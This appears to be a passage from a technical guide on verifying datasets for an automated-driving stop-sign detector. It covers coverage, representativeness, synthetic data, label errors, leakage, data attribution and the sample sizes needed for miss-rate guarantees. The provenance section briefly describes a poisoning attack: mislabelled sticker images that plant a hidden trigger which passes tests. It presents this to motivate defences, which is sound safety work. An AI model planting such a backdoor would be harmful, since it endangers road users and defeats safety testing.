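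The check on UK signs removes irrelevant data by deleting German signs, but it does not supply the British signs that Germany lacks. In British images, most signs also stand on the left because drivers keep left, while in German recordings most stand on the right. The gap between the two countries is smaller for stop signs than for the other classes because both countries use a red octagon.

Merging the wildlife warnings does not meet the balance requirement, because the detector can no longer tell those signs apart. That may be harmless if the car reacts to deer and cattle the same way. In that case the developers should change the requirement and record the reason. The UK regulations also define far more signs than the 43 classes in the German data.

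The completeness check has the most serious fault. The requirement is about combinations of features, but the shortage the developers found and fixed was in one level of one feature, heavy rain. They could have enough images of every level of rain and every level of fog without a single image showing rain and fog together.

### Counting the combinations

The 1,728 combinations come from three features with four levels each and three features with three levels each. Hawkins wants the features present for all classes of sign, and with 43 classes that makes 74,304 cells, one for each combination in each class. The dataset has about 52,000 images, so at least 22,000 cells are empty. If the classes are equal in size, each has about 1,200 images, and the stop signs could not fill their 1,728 cells even if every image showed different conditions.

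One image per cell would be little evidence anyway. Thirty per cell would require 51,840 images of stop signs alone, about as many as the dataset contains for all classes. Video frames also show the same signs repeatedly. If each sign appears in 30 frames, 52,000 images show only about 1,700 different signs.

Software testers have a cheaper criterion. Combinatorial coverage of strength t, as *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines it, is the number of combinations of t factor values that appear in a test set, divided by the number possible. With t = 2, the data needs to contain only every pair of values, such as high fog with a half-hidden sign. Two four-level features have 16 pairs of values, a four-level and a three-level feature have 12, and two three-level features have 9. The total is:

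3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183 pairs

Each image contains 15 of these pairs, so about 20 well-chosen images could cover all 183. Adding the sign class as a seventh factor raises the number of pairs to 1,086, which 52,000 images could still easily cover.

A score of 100% proves that each pair of conditions occurs at least once in the data, but not that any given one of the 847 triples does. For example, Hawkins's domain experts singled out fog with an obscured sign in low light as especially hard. A dataset can contain every pair of these three conditions without containing all three together.

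Coverage also doesn't measure variety within a cell. For example, the cell for 50% obscuration might contain only signs with leaves over the lower half. Nor does it count conditions missing from the list of features. Hawkins's simplified list omits snow, dirt on the lens and the distance to the sign, although distance is central to the safety requirement.

The criterion suits ordinary programs better than trained networks. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults are deterministic, so a test set reveals the fault if it includes the combination that triggers it even once. A network learns from repetition, and one foggy, half-hidden sign among 50,000 images may have no noticeable effect on its weights. They therefore propose counting how often each combination occurs. This fits the definition of coverage needed for a contract, which requires enough examples of the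 assumed conditions.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Hawkins asks only for "viable" combinations, so somebody has to decide which combinations are viable. Excluding glare in the dark, for example, would remove a quarter of the 1,728 combinations, but it would be a mistake if "glare" includes the headlights of oncoming cars.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for removing a combination. One is that the combination can be shown from physics to be impossible or harmless. The other is that it seems very improbable from recorded data, but removing it for that reason relaxes the requirement and needs the certification authority's agreement.

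Stefani and colleagues use the example of a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It takes five inputs, including the altitude difference between the aircraft and the time until they are closest. Dividing the inputs into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice cut this to 192,000. They then removed altitude differences above 633 feet, which cannot lead to a conflict within ten seconds, because an aircraft can climb or descend at most 533 feet in that time at the maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute, and the danger zone is 100 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2.62% of the remaining 76,416 combinations.

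The method is useful because it lists the untested combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests. But the exclusions need careful review. Of the 6,455 combinations that occurred in the simulations, 4,454 were among those removed, so most of the removed combinations were evidently possible, and the argument for excluding them is that they are harmless. An encounter between diverging aircraft is harmless only if the network does not advise a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft. By far the largest cut came from fixing two inputs, so the result does not cover intruders that climb or descend.

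For a camera, the physics is harder to write down. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car using its high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Hardly any dataset of normal driving contains this combination, but it is within the operating domain, and they recommend including such cases in the verification data. It can be reasonable to collect fewer images of a combination because it is rare, but that is seldom a good reason to leave it out.

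### Coverage and representativeness

Coverage is whether a condition appears in the data at all, and representativeness is whether it appears as often as it does in operation. A dataset can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the stop-sign detector encounters fog as shown below, and a second team builds a test set with equal numbers of images at each fog level.

| Fog | Share of driving | Share of balanced set | Miss rate |
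|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 25% | 2% |
| Low | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| Medium | 3% | 25% | 10% |
| High | 1% | 25% | 40% |

The detector misses 14% of signs on the balanced set but would miss 2.7% on the road. The balanced set covers every level of fog, but its overall miss rate is too high for the road because thick fog makes up a quarter of the set and a much smaller share of actual driving.

Balancing the training data is still sensible. The loss adds up errors over all images, so if 1% of them show thick fog, the network can perform badly on those images with little increase in the total loss. Adding foggy images makes errors in fog count for more. Hawkins therefore asks for balanced development data but advises against balancing the verification data in the same way.

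The verification set in the example does not match the proportions of conditions in operation either, because the team added images from the extremes of each feature. Adding them was reasonable, since 10,000 images in natural proportions would include only about 100 with thick fog. But the team should then report a miss rate for each condition and weight the rates by each condition's share of driving, as Herd and colleagues do in their contracts, instead of quoting one rate for the whole set.

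Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend taking the shares from real-world records where these exist, and otherwise from representative simulations, a physically motivated assumption or expert judgement, in that order. If none of these is available, developers should flag the parameter as undefined.

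To compare the dataset with the target, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests standard statistical tests such as chi-squared. Stefani and colleagues found chi-squared unsuitable for large datasets. If fog makes up 1% of driving and 1.2% of the images, the difference passes the test at the usual 5% level with 1,000 images and fails it with 52,000, although the mismatch is the same and hardly matters. They prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not grow with the number of images. With P(x) for the share of condition x in operation and Q(x) for its share in the data, it is:

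D = sum over x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

It is zero when the shares match. As a rule of thumb, Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and values of 0.5 or more as failures. The balanced set above correctly fails, with a score of 0.97.

Suppose a dataset has no thick fog, and the missing 1% is clear weather instead. Under Stefani and colleagues' rule of giving an empty bin a share of one in a million, it scores 0.08, which counts as good. The divergence weights each gap by the condition's frequency, so a dataset can score well even if it lacks a rare and dangerous condition. Stefani and colleagues therefore require a separate check of combinations afterwards. Their comparison also treats one parameter at a time, so a dataset could have the right share of fog and the right share of dawn but far too few foggy dawns.

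### Conditions nobody listed

All of this depends on an adequate list of features. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a pair of measures by de Gelder and colleagues that helps assess this. One measures how much of the operational design domain the recorded driving covers, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the listed categories. If, for example, 3% of recordings fit no category, the list is incomplete and someone should look at those recordings.

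Other methods start from the detector's errors. A network computes a long list of numbers for each image, called its learned features, and gives similar numbers to images it treats as similar. Spotlight searches for clusters of images with similar features and high error rates. A person must then work out what the images in a cluster have in common, perhaps a kind of sign mounting that nobody had considered. DOMINO, a related tool, takes its features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and describes each cluster automatically. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that it is often unclear what the images in such a cluster have in common, so developers don't know which new images to collect.

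One method describes objects along dimensions that safety experts chose in advance. CLIP tags every object along these dimensions, and a search algorithm looks for combinations of tags with unusually high error rates. The search can find, for example, that the perception model performs poorly on dirty signs at dusk, but it cannot find a weakness that depends on something outside the chosen dimensions. A thorough search therefore also needs a method that isn't limited to those dimensions.

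Automatic tags are sometimes wrong, and this tends to hide weaknesses. Suppose 70% of the signs tagged "dirty" are dirty and 95% of those tagged "clean" are clean, and the detector misses 16% of the first group and 5% of the second. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the tagger's, the correction of Gannamaneni and colleagues gives the miss rate for truly dirty signs:

(0.16 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.21

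So the detector misses 21% of dirty signs, not 16%. Their experiments indicate that the tagger's errors and the detector's are sometimes related. For example, a small, dark, half-hidden sign is hard for both. When the errors are related, the correction needs extra terms that are laborious to estimate.

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, used a language model to suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection and reviewed the list by hand. Among 1,000 driving frames, only two were tagged as night and three as glare. No method of choosing test frames can make up for so few examples, and Hüger recommends stating explicitly that the evidence is limited when reporting such results.

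Hüger then selected the 200 frames with the highest risk scores. In 98.5% of them the detector missed at least one pedestrian, against 34.0% in a random selection. This comparison overstates the benefit of the risk scores, because a frame with a missed pedestrian counted only if it also belonged to a risk group. Since 634 of the 1,000 frames had a risk score of zero, a random selection could hardly exceed 37%. The share of pedestrians missed was lower in the high-risk frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%), probably because the tags for small, crowded and occluded pedestrians came from the detector's own output. A frame in which it detected nobody could not receive one of these tags, however many people were there.

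Density measures do not use tags. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, shows how to find images in sparsely filled regions of the feature space. It cautions that a gap in a two-dimensional plot may be an artefact of compressing the features. Density measures find rare images, but they cannot find conditions that have no images at all. To find those, developers have to record on the intended routes and look for frames that are far from everything in the training set.

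### Whether higher coverage means fewer misses

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence that coverage matters more than the number of images. The researchers trained image networks to recognize two properties at once, such as shape and colour, on only some of the combinations, then tested them on the rest. The networks did better on the unseen combinations when the training data included more values of each property and more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. This suggests that adding 10,000 images of stop signs in sunshine would not make up for having none in fog.

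They also proved that two combinations per value are enough if the network represents each combination as the sum of its parts. Networks learned this structure only when the training data was very diverse. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from reliable. The images were simple and the task was classification, so detection on the road is probably harder.

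A robotics experiment supports measuring coverage by pairs. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), success on new tasks levelled off after training on about 16 of 64 possible combinations of instructions, and pairwise coverage helped to explain success beyond what the size of the training set explained. Small training sets that included every instruction but few of the pairs gave poor results.

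Other findings count against treating coverage as a predictor. *Silent Success* (2026) reports that Inozemtseva and Holmes examined 31,000 test suites for ordinary software and, after controlling for suite size, found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and faults found. Lanus and colleagues varied how unevenly combinations occurred in the training data for several classical learning algorithms. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

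How often a condition appears in the training data does not by itself determine how well a detector handles it. *Why Domain Matters* (2026) found that underwater object detectors did best on blue images, although these were underrepresented in training. Their mAP was more than 20 points higher on blue images than on images with natural colours. Colour probably correlates with other conditions that make objects easy or hard to see, and some of these can stay hard even if they are common in the training data and developers add more images of them.

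A detector used outside its training conditions may fail in the more dangerous way, by missing objects. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detectors on images from new conditions, and many lost more recall than precision, missing many more mines but raising few extra false alarms. If a stop-sign detector failed this way, a gap in its training data would go unnoticed until the car passed a sign without braking.

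These experiments justify treating an empty cell as a warning, but not inferring a miss rate from a coverage score, because none of them measured a road-sign detector's misses at different levels of coverage.

### Synthetic images as evidence

Developers cannot collect heavy-rain data on demand, and some combinations of conditions are too dangerous to stage. Synthetic data can supply rare conditions in any quantity, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) names this as the main advantage of such data. Hawkins's developers used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspected random samples of the generated images.

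Inspecting the generated images can show when the generator has erased or repainted a sign, making the label wrong. But it can't show whether the network reacts to generated rain as it does to real rain, so the developers also need some real images of the condition. Suppose the detector misses 12% of signs in 300 real images of heavy rain, but only 4% when the developers add synthetic rain to dry images of the same signs. The synthetic rain is then too easy for the detector, and filling the empty cells with it would raise the coverage score without covering real heavy rain.

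Fog can also be checked against physics, because real fog reduces contrast more at greater distances. At a visibility of 200 metres, a sign 20 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast, and one 80 metres away keeps about 30%. A filter that fades the whole image evenly doesn't reproduce this difference, and its error is largest for the distant signs that matter to the 80-metre requirement.

Agreement under mild conditions does not guarantee agreement under severe ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined how well synthetic corruptions predict which images a model will get wrong when real conditions change. The corruptions were useful when the real conditions were mild, but in extreme conditions their ranking of the images was close to chance. Heavy rain, for which Hawkins's developers had too few real images, is nearer the extreme end.

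Synthetic images need less justification in training than in testing. If generated rain is a poor imitation, a test on real rain will reveal that the training did not work. But a network trained and tested on the same generator's images may have learned that generator's particular streaks, and the test would not reveal this. The verification team should therefore test on real images or, failing that, on images from a different generator. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers should record a simulator's configuration and that the simulator may need its own approval, as some tools for aircraft software do.

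The coverage table should also list real and synthetic images separately. A reviewer will find 960 images of heavy rain less convincing if only 60 are real and the other 900 come from a generator whose output nobody has compared with real rain.

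## Whether the labels are right, and how data faults reach the model

An image of a half-hidden stop sign in fog adds to coverage only if somebody has labelled the sign. Training and testing both treat the labels as correct, so the same labelling mistake can spoil both the detector and its test.

| Label fault | Effect on the trained detector | Effect on the measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | Training penalizes it for finding the sign | Finding the sign counts as a false detection, and missing it goes unnoticed |
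| Loose or misplaced box | It learns imprecise positions | An accurate box may fail the IoU threshold |
| Wrong class | It learns to confuse the two classes | A correct detection counts as an error |
| Inconsistent boxes for half-hidden signs | It learns a compromise between the labellers' habits | The result depends on who labelled the test image |

Hawkins requires each box to contain the whole sign, including any hidden part, so that the boxes are consistent. Suppose half the labellers ignore this rule. For a sign 40 pixels high with its lower half behind a hedge, some boxes will be 40 pixels high and others 20. A detector trained on both may predict a height of 30. The predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.67 with either label, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5, even though a box that is too short makes the sign appear farther away than it is.

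*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 recurring kinds of annotation error from interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes. The causes included vague rules for hidden objects, labellers who approved automatic labels too readily, and too few reviewers. One expert objected to guidelines that run to 140 pages. In Hawkins's example, the developers trained their labellers and checked a random sample of boxes, but the example sets no limit on the error rate, so it is unclear what result would have failed the check.

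### How missing labels distort the score

Suppose the test images contain 1,000 real stop signs, and the labellers overlooked 50 of them.

| | Labelled signs | Unlabelled signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Found by the detector | 930 | 10 | 940 |
| Missed by the detector | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Miss rate | 2.1% | 80% | 6.0% |

The evaluator sees only the first column and reports a miss rate of 2.1%, but the detector misses 6% of the signs and fails the 95% requirement. The ten unlabelled signs that the detector found count as false detections. If an engineer raised the confidence threshold to remove them, the detector would miss more real signs.

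Small, dark or half-hidden signs are hard for both people and detectors to spot, so the signs the labellers overlooked are likely to be ones the detector also misses. The measured miss rate is therefore probably too low. If the labellers had overlooked signs at random, the measured miss rate would be about right and only the measured precision would be too low.

### What audits have found

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) audited the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, the driving dataset that Salay and colleagues used. Several people marked every person they could see, and groups of 11 then answered short questions about each box, such as whether it showed a real human. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. Among clear cases at least 25 pixels tall and outside the regions KITTI marks as "don't care", the audit found 97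 pedestrians without a label and 109 with a badly placed box. The published figure of "at least 18%" faulty labels includes both kinds of error, and missing pedestrians account for about half of it.

The group then relabelled four datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Experts searched a sample of images for objects missing from the old and new labels.

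| Dataset | Missing from original labels | Missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's 41.5% figure is partly a matter of convention, because it includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the original labellers deliberately left out. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels high, the missing labels amount to only 2.4% of the original number. But a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 19 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so the signs that matter most for the 80-metre requirement are in the size range where labels are least reliable.

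Correcting KITTI's labels lowered the average precision of RT-DETR-L, a detector fine-tuned on the original labels, from 78.5 to 27.3. The score of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 because some of its apparent false detections were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. The fine-tuned detectors had probably learned not to detect the kinds of object that KITTI leaves unlabelled.

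Position labels can be wrong too. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, and in that time a car at 30 m/s moves three metres. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten sequences from each of three datasets and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. When they added errors of this size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, a leading detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best method. This fault should not affect stop signs, because they don't move, but nobody could check the 1.2-metre requirement against labels with errors of 2.5 metres.

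Contradictory labels also limit the score a detector can reach. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) estimates this limit at between 62.6 and 67.5 mAP on the LVIS dataset. If the stop-sign test labels were as contradictory, no detector could reach the required 0.90.

### Finding label errors from the loss

Relabelling everything is expensive, so developers try to find the suspicious labels first. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) do this with the training loss, which measures how much the detector's predictions disagree with the labels. Their method needs a two-stage detector, in which the first stage proposes regions likely to contain an object and the second refines each box and names its class.

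1. Train the detector on the existing labels, including the faulty ones.
2. Run it on each image, and add the labelled boxes to its proposals so that every label gets checked.
3. For each box, calculate the loss for class and for position in both stages, and add up the four values.
4. Sort the boxes by total loss and have a person review those at the top.

The class part of the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gives to the labelled class. If a stop sign is labelled correctly and the detector gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02. If the sign is mislabelled "yield" and the detector gives "yield" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A missing label produces a high loss when the detector is confident that a sign is there, and a misplaced box produces a high position loss.

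The reviewers checked the 200 most suspicious boxes in each dataset. They found 96 label errors in KITTI and 34 in BDD, another driving dataset. Most of the KITTI errors were labels with no visible object, typically because a vehicle such as a bus had moved in front of it.

The method can't find a sign that both the labellers and the detector missed, because the label and the prediction agree that nothing is there. These signs made the miss rate in the example look too low. The method also fails if the labellers all made the same mistake and the detector learned it from them.

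This helps to explain why such methods do better on artificial errors than on real ones. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) reports that its method typically recognized over 90% of missing and spurious boxes when 5% of labels were faulty, but the researchers had inserted these faults. Of the real errors in the 2026 audit, loss inspection found 41% in Cityscapes and 25% in KITTI, and only about one in five of its warnings was correct. Simply sorting a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence found more of the errors, 44% and 62%, although that test used a different detector.

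Correcting labels can also introduce errors. In the 2025 audit, the cheapest procedure asked 11 people only whether the box showed a pedestrian. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling of this kind introduced more errors than it removed.

### How many labels to check

Loss inspection cannot show how many errors remain, so a safety case also needs a random audit. Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of boxes are faulty. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of drawing n good boxes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The auditor therefore needs a sample of 299 boxes with no faults, or 473 with at most one. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 boxes with no faults.

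Checking a sample of existing boxes can't reveal signs that were never labelled, so the auditor must also sample images and search them without seeing the existing labels. If one frame in 20 shows a stop sign, finding 299 signs takes about 6,000 frames. Each should be a different sign, because 30 frames of the same sign are likely to repeat the same mistake. A highway authority's inventory of signs would help, since it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the sign in an image.

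The permitted label error rate depends on the guarantee. Let m be the miss rate measured on labelled signs and e the share of real signs without a label. The detector may have found all the unlabelled signs or none of them, so its true miss rate lies between these limits:

m × (1 − e) and m × (1 − e) + e

With m = 4% and e = 3%, the true miss rate is between 3.9% and 6.9%, so it is unclear whether the detector meets a limit of 5%. A larger test set with the same labelling quality would not narrow this range, because its width is always e. With e = 0.5%, the range is 4.0% to 4.5%, and the detector passes, leaving aside the test's sampling error.

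A requirement to miss at most one sign in 2,000 is much harder to check. The permitted miss rate is 0.05%, so e would have to be perhaps 0.01%, and confirming that would mean checking about 30,000 different signs and finding no labelling faults. After relabelling, Cityscapes still lacked labels for 3.8% of its objects. Developers with a limited budget should spend it on the test labels first, because random errors do less harm in training than in testing.

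### The same street in training and test

A test with perfect labels can still mislead if its data overlaps with the training data, a problem called leakage. Hawkins's developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If they chose individual video frames at random, a sign that appears in 30 frames would contribute about 24 to training and six to the test. The detector could then pass by recognizing signs it saw in training. A perceptual hash, a short code that barely changes when an image changes slightly, can detect near-duplicate frames, but it may not match frames of the same sign taken from 20 and 60 metres.

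Splitting a dataset by time helps keep the same moving objects from appearing in both training and test data. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) divides recordings only where the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so the same pedestrian is unlikely to appear in both. But signs and buildings can appear in both because they are still there when the car returns. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that over 80% of test samples in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, were within five metres of a training sample. Some networks that draw road maps from camera images lost more than 45 points of mAP when the researchers separated training and test data by place.

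Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, show that the memory is tied to particular places. They trained driving models on the original split of the NAVSIM dataset and on a geographic split, then compared them on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes were within four metres of a training scene. Models trained on the geographic split scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, while a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the original split also predicted roads that were not visible to any camera.

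Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in performance, but they tested on partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues later repeated the removal and tested on recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. These models plan a path instead of detecting signs, so the effect may differ in size for a sign detector. A sign detector could still learn to expect a stop sign beside a particular building, and then detect a faded sign there that it would miss at a new junction.

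The stop-sign developers should therefore assign each neighbourhood and each drive entirely to either training or testing. If the car will only serve a fixed route, it may be acceptable for the model to memorise that route. The contract must then state the assumption that the car stays on the route and that the route's signs and surroundings do not change.

### Retraining on faulty or reduced data

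The most direct way to learn how a data fault affects the detector is to create the fault, retrain and measure the result. Experiments of this kind suggest that detectors tolerate random faults fairly well:

- Schubert and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels in BDD, in equal parts missing, spurious, misplaced and wrongly classified. This cost at most 3.9 points of mAP.
- *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) removed half of the boxes from KITTI's training labels, and average precision for cars fell from 0.629 to 0.518.

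Badly placed boxes can do more damage. In *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation* (2018), a detector missed over 70% of pedestrians when trained on boxes from a wireless system that located pedestrians with a median error of 1.32 metres, compared with 17.3% when trained on clean labels. *FMG-Det* (2025) found that errors in box position are more harmful when training examples are few, as they would be for half-hidden signs in fog.

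Real faults are often concentrated in a few conditions, so the experiments with random faults may understate the harm. Suppose a training set has 10,000 stop signs, 200 of them half hidden in fog, and labellers skip 100 of those. Then 1% of all labels are missing, but in this condition the network is penalized for half of the signs it finds. Correcting real faults can greatly improve results. In *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018), cleaner training labels cut the miss rate from 11.63% to 7.45%.

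Removing a group of images tests whether the detector depends on them. Developers could retrain the stop-sign detector without its foggy images and compare the miss rates in fog. They need several runs of each version, because the result also varies with the random starting weights. They also need a separate test for fog. *ROAD* (2021) describes a network trained without night videos that did worst on its night-time validation set but about as well as the others on a mixed test set. (Night scenes may simply be harder, so a fair comparison would test a network trained with night videos on the same scenes.)

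### Tracing a failure to training images

When the detector misses a sign, developers may want to know which training images contributed. Removing each of 52,000 images in turn would take 52,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to this problem in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of image i ≈ −(gradient of the loss on the failure)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on image i)

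Each gradient lists how the loss changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A negative result means that giving image i more weight in training would reduce the loss on the failure. A positive result means the image may have contributed to the miss. For a detector with 72 million weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries, so practical methods approximate it. TRAK, for example, compresses the gradients by random projection.

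The approximations are not yet reliable enough to serve as safety evidence. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that TRAK's ranking of images can differ significantly from the true one, although it identifies the most influential images. *Traceprop* (2026), which presents a competing tool, tested TRAK on a small two-class classifier. TRAK scored 0.029, where 1 means that its predictions rank the effects of retraining perfectly and 0 means no relation. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow the course of training and concludes that users cannot tell how large the error is in a given run.

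There is even less evidence for large detectors. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) improved on TRAK, but its vision tests used image classifiers trained on 50,000 images. Detectors are also harder to analyze because a missed sign has no predicted box, so the analyst first has to choose which loss to trace, such as the loss at the sign's true position.

Tracing can still help developers decide what to investigate. If many of the 50 most influential images show half-hidden signs without labels, developers can add the missing labels, retrain the model and test it on other half-hidden signs. They should compare the result with that of a model retrained after correcting the same number of randomly chosen images. The safety case can then cite the retraining experiment, which doesn't depend on the accuracy of the influence scores.

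### Where the data came from

All these checks are reliable only if the images and labels came from known sources and nobody has altered them since. Suppose an attacker adds 200 images of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The network may learn to misread any stop sign with the sticker and still pass every test that doesn't include the sticker. Loss inspection may not find the false labels either, because the trained network predicts those labels and so their loss is low.

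Developers can record the source of each file and store a cryptographic hash, a code that reveals any later change. The hash does not reveal changes made before it was recorded. *Traceprop* points out that tools for tracking data do not score its influence on the model, and that existing tools that score influence are not connected to records of the data's origin, so developers have to link the two themselves.

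The records also need to cover the data behind any weights taken from another network. Hawkins's developers started from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Faults in the truck's training data may still affect the network after retraining. If the truck had driven through the test streets, splitting the new images by place would not remove the leakage.

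## How much testing a stated detection rate needs

A detector may do better on a sample of signs than it would on the road, so a probabilistic guarantee needs two numbers: the miss rate the detector must not exceed, and the probability that a detector with a higher miss rate passes the test. Statisticians often write the second number as δ, and a test with δ = 5% has 95% confidence. The calculations below assume that the labels are right and that the test signs are a random sample of those the contract covers.

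### A test without a single miss

The calculation is the one behind the label audit, with missed signs in place of faulty boxes. A detector that misses a share p of all signs finds n independent signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the test is long enough when this is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the number of signs:

n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the results are as follows:

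| Miss rate to rule out | Independent signs, none missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

Ruling out a low miss rate p at 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ p test signs, with none missed. Halving p roughly doubles that number, while raising the confidence to 99% increases it by only about half. For a 5% miss rate, the higher confidence takes 90 signs instead of 59.

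ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise when no component is defective, applies the same reasoning to distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous events per mile, the car must drive −ln(δ) ÷ A miles without one. If A is one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles, the required distance is 2,996 miles. At two signs per mile, the car passes about 5,990 signs over that distance, which matches the table.

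### A test with some misses

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 signs. Engineers can instead plan a longer test that allows one miss in 93 signs, two in 124 or four in 181, and still rule out a 5% miss rate. The detector with a 1% miss rate passes the 181-sign test about 96% of the time.

The exact binomial interval works for any number of misses. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 1,000 signs. The upper end of the 95% interval is the miss rate at which 40 or fewer misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which 40 or more misses would have that probability. The interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%. A contract sets only an upper limit, so the whole 5% error probability can go to the upper end, which lowers it to 5.2%. Missing 40 signs therefore doesn't establish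 with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, which would require 38 or fewer misses in 1,000 signs.

The binomial calculation needs a yes or no for each sign. Hoeffding's bound also works for averages of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of frames in which the detector missed each sign:

upper limit = measured average + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

The bound is much looser. For an average of 4% over 1,000 signs, it gives an upper limit of 7.9%. Even with no misses, it takes 600 signs to show a miss rate below 5%, and about 1.5 million to show one below 0.1%.

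*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses a sharper bound, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which takes the stronger result from two inequalities. With this bound, the limit in the example is 5.5%. When there are no misses, it agrees with the zero-failure formula.

### Thirty frames of the same sign

All of these formulas count independent trials, and video frames are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between misses in two frames of the same sign. It is 0 if a miss in one frame has no bearing on the next, and 1 if the detector finds each sign in all its frames or in none. If σ² is the variance for one frame, the variance of the number of misses in m frames of one sign is:

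m × σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The last factor is called the design effect. With 30 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. A test of 3,000 frames then carries as much information as about 194 independent frames (3,000 ÷ 15.5). If the detector misses nothing, the test supports an upper limit of about 1.5% on the miss rate, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

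A faster camera adds little, because at a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the frames of one sign count as at most two independent trials, however many there are. A test on 100 signs therefore counts as at most 200 trials. The correlation also has to be estimated from data, and a test without misses contains no information about it. In that case the cautious choice is to count each sign as one trial, so 100 signs without a miss give an upper limit of 3% on the miss rate.

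The design effect corrects the precision of an average, but it doesn't account for kinds of sign that are missing from the test. If 1% of signs are so faded or oddly mounted that the detector always misses them, a test of 100 signs has a 37% chance of including none of them.

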